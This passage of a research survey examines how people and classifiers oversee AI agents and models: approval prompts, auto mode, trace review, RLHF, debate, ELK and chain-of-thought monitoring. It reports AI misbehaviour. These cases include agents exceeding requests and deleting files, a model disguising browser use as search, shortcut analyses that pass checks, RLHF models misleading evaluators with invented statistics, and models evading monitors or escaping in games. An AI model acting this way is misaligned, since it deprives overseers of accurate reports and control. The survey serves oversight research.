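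Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. Of the misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, 13 were also covered by OpenAI's existing tests. The simulation correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

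The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than a no-change guess in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It did better in the categories that changed a lot, which an overseer most needs to know about, beating the guess in 8 of 11. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

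Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. Such a difference would have mattered in the Grok case. Replaying posts from X could have exposed the revived instructions only if engineers had run the posts through the code that added those instructions, rather than feeding them straight to the language model.

Simulation would have had a better chance of catching the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because it was common and easy to see in a single answer. Someone would still have had to count flattery as a fault, and OpenAI's release tests at the time did not. Simulation is also little help with rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for such cases.

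The simulation produces only one new answer per conversation, and the user's messages come from conversations with the old model. It can show that a new model flatters a user, but not how the user would reply or whether weeks of flattery would change their decisions.

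## Supervising AI agents by approving commands and reviewing finished work

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex may carry out hundreds of actions in one session. It combines a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. The user describes a goal, and the model selects one action after another until it signals that the task is done. People supervise this work mainly by approving actions and reviewing the result.

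### What a permission prompt shows

The model needs a surrounding program to carry out actions such as opening a file. The model writes out the action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. The program can pause before any action to let the user allow or refuse it.

The information in a permission prompt depends on the kind of action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, the most informative prompts show a plan or a preview of the changed lines in a file. But most prompts in commercial products ask about a command and show only that command, on one line.

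In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The permission prompt showed the script but not the line that would change. It also included an option not to be asked about that editing command again, though the agent could later use the command on other files.

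A short command can reveal even less. A prompt to run a project's setup script gives the name of the script, and the user would have to open it to learn what it does. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and judged that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports, automatic approval had contributed. (People publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the counts say little about how often prompts fail.)

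### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. Both posts promote auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow an action.

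A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 97 percent. Anthropic suspects that people approve commands out of habit, partly because users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, which happens less often with a single command.

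The August post describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published totals give this breakdown:

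| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier, because they refused only about 15 percent of the commands it blocked. They refused 5 percent of the commands it allowed.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the dangerous command's timing was not random, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

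The August post gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier on this test. This is a serious gap because an overseer who refused every command would have scored 100 percent. In March, Anthropic had reported that auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

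These rates give the classifier a d′ of about 3.6, although they come from different sets of actions. If the testers refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts (3 percent of the time), their d′ was only about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would mean they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to object.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, a classifier can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 harmless ones. It may still be worth using, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task when a harmless action is blocked.

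Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier and commissioned the test, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The gap between 14 and 89 percent is too large for these factors to reverse, though it could be much smaller among developers guarding their own work. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval does not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

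Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

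### Tiredness, habit or missing information

The testers might have approved dangerous commands because they were tired or because they could not tell what the commands would do. Tiredness during the session can explain only part of the result, since they approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start. Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous", which suggests that the danger was not hidden inside a script. The remaining possible explanations are habits the testers already had, haste, and difficulty reading commands.

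Developers describe all of these except the last. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests became familiar, then "stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Yet 48 percent believed they read the requests carefully. Anthropic tested different people, but its results are a reason to doubt such self-assessments.

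People did better in an experiment with clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. Each prompt described the action in plain language and stated any data, recipient or amount of money involved. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones and only 6 percent of the necessary ones, a d′ of about 1.8.

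Plain language probably helped, but people also had only 18 decisions to make, and unrequested actions were far more common than dangerous commands were in Anthropic's test. Some approvals were not mistakes. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome.

Yan's experiment also casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Some participants first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who approved everything by hand. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the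 risk. (Yan recruited some of these participants later, so the groups were not fully randomised, and 18 prompts are too few to say much about a long day of coding.)

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by showing Anthropic's dangerous commands to similar developers who had no task to finish, and asking what each command would do. Correct answers would point to habit or haste, while wrong ones would mean that developers need prompts that describe the commands' effects.

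Even a careful and rested expert could not predict the effects of many real commands from the approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent work on a provisional copy of the files. Their system, YoloFS, lists what the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and the user then keeps or discards the changes. The user must still approve access to sensitive files beforehand, because discarding changes cannot undo the agent's reading of a password. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents that could see the effects of their own commands repaired the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. To do so, the user would have to recognise the damage in the list.

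People can also be wrong about what a refusal does. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer could not tell whether this respected the refusal. A refusal might mean that the agent must not run this command or that it must not pursue this approach at all, and the prompt did not let the developer specify which.

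### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many people turn off the approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

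Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it matches the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study, adds that manual approval was the default setting at the time, so some of the shift may come from users changing the setting to suit preferences they already had. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who stopped using it.

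More interruptions do not necessarily mean better oversight, because a user who has turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and has to interrupt instead. To find out whether experienced users catch more mistakes, researchers would have to count the harmful actions that nobody interrupted. Users must also be watching the agent to interrupt it in time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40 percent let them run with little active monitoring.

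### A good answer from one fly

Many users prefer to check the finished work. Passi and Singh describe how difficult this can be in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork with a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept.

One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated how fast each fly moved in every frame. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across all the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the known answer to pass.

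When the team checked the agent's method, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. It had taken one fly with plenty of data and used copies of that data to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The agent's method would probably fail on the next group of flies, just as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would fail on a husky in snow. The team could check the agent's number against a known answer, but in real research there is none, so scientists have to rely on the method to justify the number. A simple way to expose this particular shortcut would have been to have the agent also report how much the flies differed from one another, which would have been zero for copies of one fly.

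Ryo also described an error that a reviewer can miss even when looking at the analysis itself. In another task, the agent had to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. It calculated the leg's speed and labeled the leg as in the air whenever the speed passed a cut-off. It then had to match these labels with a separate file that recorded when the fly was walking.

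Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. If the leg changed between ground and air every ten frames, one label in ten would be wrong.

### Showing critical cues instead of everything

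Reading the full record of an agent's work, its trace, is often impractical. Passi and Singh take an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, to produce the names of two cities. A summary by the agent would be shorter, but a model's written account of its reasoning is not always accurate.

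According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight of an agent has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls do.
- **Observation** of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- **Control** over what it may do, such as which files it can open.
- **Intervention** in time to stop or repair a failure.

Knowledge and observation together correspond closely to epistemic access, and control and intervention correspond closely to causal power. Passi and Singh argue that companies have emphasised intervention, and to some extent control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users can then pause the agent but have no good way to know when they should.

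They propose showing the cues that reveal important failures, in time for someone to act. Ryo's graph of the fly's movements is an example. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the lines for the two legs should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, a biologist can see in seconds, without reading any code, that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

This proposal would miss the one-frame error, however, because the lines would still alternate. A cue reveals only the kinds of failure it is sensitive to, and somebody has to anticipate them. To catch the shifted labels, Ryo would need another check, such as comparing a few of them with the original video. This is a good reason to keep the full trace behind the cues. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58 percent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, although 42 percent sometimes cut short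 or skipped their review of its reasoning.

Passi and Singh give detailed examples from a team of scientists whose job was to study agents' mistakes, but they did not measure whether critical cues help people find more errors. Most users also have less time and expertise than these scientists.

### How well people find errors in traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft and the University of Washington, tested several ways of presenting the trace of a web-browsing agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports their three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

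In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed this, and they still did not get the right answer.

The next study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when it listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but participants' explanations suggest a reason for it. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can still carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, as happened in the fruit-fly analysis.

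For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Accuracy was 77 percent with this interface and 73 percent with the ordinary one. Participants also correctly identified wrong answers faster with the new interface, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The entire gain in overall accuracy came from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Green check marks next to the requirements may have contributed, since the interface showed one whenever the agent's trace reported success, even if the report was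 false.

With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in error detection. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which probably made the two interfaces' results more similar than they would be in everyday use.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for coding agents. The researchers wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten traces from real sessions, for example about where an error had occurred. People answered more accurately and quickly with a visual display of the trace than with the agent's ordinary log. But a question about where an error occurred reveals that there was one, and people debugging a failed run also already know that something went wrong. An overseer usually has to decide first whether anything is wrong, and at that stage the participants in the Microsoft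 study still missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

### What automated review leaves to people

The best argument for automated review is that, unlike human review, it checks every risky command equally thoroughly. The realistic alternative is often no review. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans.

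The classifier checks for dangerous actions and does not assess the quality of the work. An agent that copies one fly's data to represent a group does nothing dangerous, and auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. People still have to judge whether the result is right. Automated approval could give them more time to do so, provided they do not take the absence of a warning as a sign of good work.

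The classifier evaluates a command using the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users therefore need to know that a vague instruction can weaken the protection.

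Users also have to specify which places the classifier should trust. By default, it trusts only the project the agent is working in, and users can add their organisation's code, storage and internal services. To do this safely, a user has to know who can read each storage location, which database serves real customers and which running jobs belong to colleagues. A mistake could affect many later actions, and the user might not see a prompt that reveals it.

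Other limits can have unforeseen effects too. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Even rules that forbid whole categories of action may have gaps. When Yan simulated such rules, an AI model that sorted tools into the categories let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked.

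When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user may then have to judge a difficult request after hours without watching the agent, much like Bainbridge's operator who must suddenly take over a plant. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. To follow this advice, users have to recognise such a change before the agent makes it, because in auto mode they may never see an approval prompt.

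## Judging AI answers that evaluators cannot check themselves

The biologists who caught the fruit-fly shortcut could read the agent's code and knew how flies walk. On harder tasks, the people who evaluate an AI's answers may have neither the time nor the expertise to check them. Researchers call supervising AI systems on such tasks "scalable oversight." Most of the methods they propose either use other AI systems to help evaluators or draw evidence from how the model reached its answer.

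### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to show how bad the evaluator's position could become. In it, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the predicted video instead, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

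If the actions stop a thief, the video shows a diamond on its pedestal, but it can look exactly the same if they let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. An evaluator who sees only the video then cannot tell these cases apart (d′ = 0), however carefully they look. But the prediction model must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report facts like this, which it represents but the video does not show.

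The obvious method is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, then hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the model's internal picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with whatever it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

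Both reporters answer every simple question correctly, so they perform equally well on the training data. If people mislabel a case, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistake. The difference appears only when a theft is too subtle for any person to notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

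More cameras would help until the system found a plan that fooled those as well. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but want a method that works even in the worst case. They search for one by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a situation in which it would fail. By the time Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outside solutions, the breaker had found such a situation for every method proposed. The same post acknowledges that these situations may never arise in practice. The thought experiment therefore shows only that honest answers to easy questions do not guarantee honest answers to hard ones.

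Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the reason why the model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, roughly that light keeps reflecting off a stable object, and testing whether that reason still applies in each new case. This does not require asking the model anything. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the image stays the same but the normal reason no longer applies. An evaluator would learn that something was wrong, though not what. The centre had no exact definition of an "explanation" for a neural network's behaviour, and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

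### Training on people's approval

The vault is imaginary, but developers do train real models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made the answers better or only more convincing.

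In the reading task, a small language model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. For each task, the researchers compared the model's answers to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

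For the reading task, the researchers tried one set of ratings made specifically for such arguments and another from a website where the public compares chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this method because the students checked programs in much the same way.

| Percentages before and after training | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
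|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific ratings | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, public ratings | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The trained model's false evidence was more convincing than the untrained model's. It backed one wrong answer with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easier to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had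 not become lazy.

Evaluators had three minutes, but most people would need about fifteen to read the whole passage. Readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers, so people could check these questions if they had enough time. The study is therefore evidence about hurried evaluators, and its models are long obsolete. But the same incentive exists wherever developers reward approval, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had a similar cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

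They also tried to read the model's errors from its internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. (Perhaps this model had no internal sign of its mistakes to find. A model can be wrong without "knowing" it.)

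### Critiques written by AI

Someone who cannot find a fault may still recognise it when it is pointed out to them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built an AI system called CriticGPT to point out faults. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the line and warned that files in a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reader who missed this can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir_old" begins with the same characters but is a different folder.

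To train the critic, the OpenAI researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several AI-written critiques of the altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that get high ratings. This method is also RLHF, so it carries the risk that Wen and colleagues identified. But these raters had planted a bug themselves, so they knew at least one thing that a good critique had to mention.

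CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI-written critique to the human one in 63 percent of comparisons.

AI critics also invent bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more imaginary ones, which resembles an overseer lowering the threshold for objecting. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques improved on this trade-off, finding about as many real problems as CriticGPT with fewer invented ones, mostly by deleting some of its comments. This suggests that they could often tell a real bug from an imaginary one, even if they would not have found the real one alone. But they reported more invented problems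 than reviewers without help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still lists invented problems as a weakness of AI critics.

In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor re-rated the answer after reading the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, this happened in only 6 percent of cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's usefulness, because the critic had selected the answers that looked suspicious, and because a persuasive critique could lower the rating of a good answer.

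The programs in the study were short, and planted bugs differ from natural ones. The purpose of better reviews was to produce better models, but the researchers did not test whether they do, because it would have cost too much.

### Debate between models

A single critic has nobody to answer it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of this with questions about science-fiction stories:

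1. Two copies of a language model read the story. The judge sees only the question and two possible answers.
2. Each copy argues for a different answer in up to 150 words, and can quote from the story.
3. Software marks a quotation as verified if those words appear in the story. The researchers tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.
4. The debaters read each other's arguments and respond, for three rounds in all.
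5. The judge chooses an answer and, if human, gives a level of confidence.

For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, a model that argued for an assigned answer and was on the wrong side half of the time. These were the percentages of correct choices:

| | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People who can read the story answer about 89 percent of such questions correctly, so debate made up for nearly all the accuracy the human judges lost by not being able to read it.

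The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became less accurate with more persuasive advisers but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the added skill helped the debater defending the true answer more than its opponent. This contrasts with the experiments by Wen and colleagues, and suggests that rewarding a model for winning approval may be much less dangerous if another model is rewarded for exposing its errors.

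When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater arguing for the right answer had made a weak case, often by picking poor quotations. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not help. Accuracy rose to 94 percent among the 65 percent of judgements made with at least 75 percent confidence.

The method relied heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story. The judges also lacked only access to the text, which they could have understood if they had read it. A verified quotation from a quantum chemistry paper would help much less if the judge could not follow the paper.

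### Later debate experiments

Results have been mixed when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser made it slightly worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific subjects such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

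Of 92 human judges, 38 (41.3 percent) chose the true claim before a debate and 53 (57.6 percent) chose it afterwards. A single adviser produced no improvement. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the judges were choosing between two claims, so the final score is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few judges, the true rate after a debate could be anywhere from about 47 to 67 percent.

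Debate helped some AI judges but not others. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models knew much more about the subjects than the human judges did, so they had less to gain from debate. The results are not enough to conclude that people are better judges of debates in general. In the 2025 study of COVID-19 claims, the AI judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

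When similar AI judges discussed a debate, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In more varied groups, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. Carro and colleagues also review experiments that use debate to train models. In one, the debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, training through debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

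### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

Experiments with today's models cannot directly show whether oversight will keep working as models improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for trends by having models of different abilities play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, villagers look for the killer among them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which the Houdini may have hidden a fault. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it, and another model narrates what happens.

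The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public leaderboard. They theorise that general ability has no effect on play below some minimum, improves it steadily above that, and stops mattering once play is as good as it can be. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, whatever their general ability.

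A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger system through nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than checking the strongest system directly, but every step must succeed. If three steps each have an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73 percent. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times out of eleven. Even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded in only 51.7 percent of cases for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames.

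At this gap, the debate judge is barely better than guessing. Debate looks like the clear winner because a judge who guesses is right half of the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

The poor result for Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it seems, because stronger Houdinis won more often by producing more sabotaged programs that worked, not by hiding their faults better. No people took part in any of the games, and the models played their roles only because the researchers asked them to, so the percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight. The method is more useful for comparing tasks, because an organisation would want to rely on those in which extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the system trying to evade oversight.

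### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, might give an evaluator some idea of how the model arrived at its result, which the vault camera could not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and government, argues for reading it and calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument, a model needs the text to work out its answer to sufficiently difficult problems, so it cannot easily leave out the important steps. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

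The argument applies only where the model needs the text. On an easier problem, it could reach a decision without writing anything and then produce a plausible justification. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can misrepresent what a model did, and tests for each:

| Possible problem | How researchers test for it |
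|---|---|
| The model had already settled on its answer and wrote a justification afterwards | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove part of the text, and see whether the answer gets worse |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the text, and see whether performance drops |

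No single test detects all three. A model could also pass every test on the problems researchers chose and still leave something out on a different problem.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates problems with a model's written reasoning from problems with its reader. The reasoning may omit the relevant information or express it unintelligibly, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. These failures resemble the points at which Gaube and colleagues say any overseer can miss a cue. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but it is unknown how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the usefulness of reasoning for predicting whether an answer was correct varied substantially with the reader's ability.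 Seeing more of a mathematical argument will help evaluators little if they cannot follow it.

By late 2026, the reasoning of some leading models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the measure as how far the reasoning contains "incriminating information" about misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most answer lengths. Gizmodo reports that in one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Davies and Bearman record a milder decline at Google DeepMind, which found that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

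OpenAI points out that its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no sign of hidden codes, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But a model that misbehaves less often may still be harder to catch when it does, and how hard it is to catch matters more to an evaluator judging one particular answer.

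Reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile only if it reveals more than the model's actions do. Davies and Bearman therefore want companies to publish how well monitors perform when given only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning so those outsiders can check the companies' figures.

### Proofs that software can check

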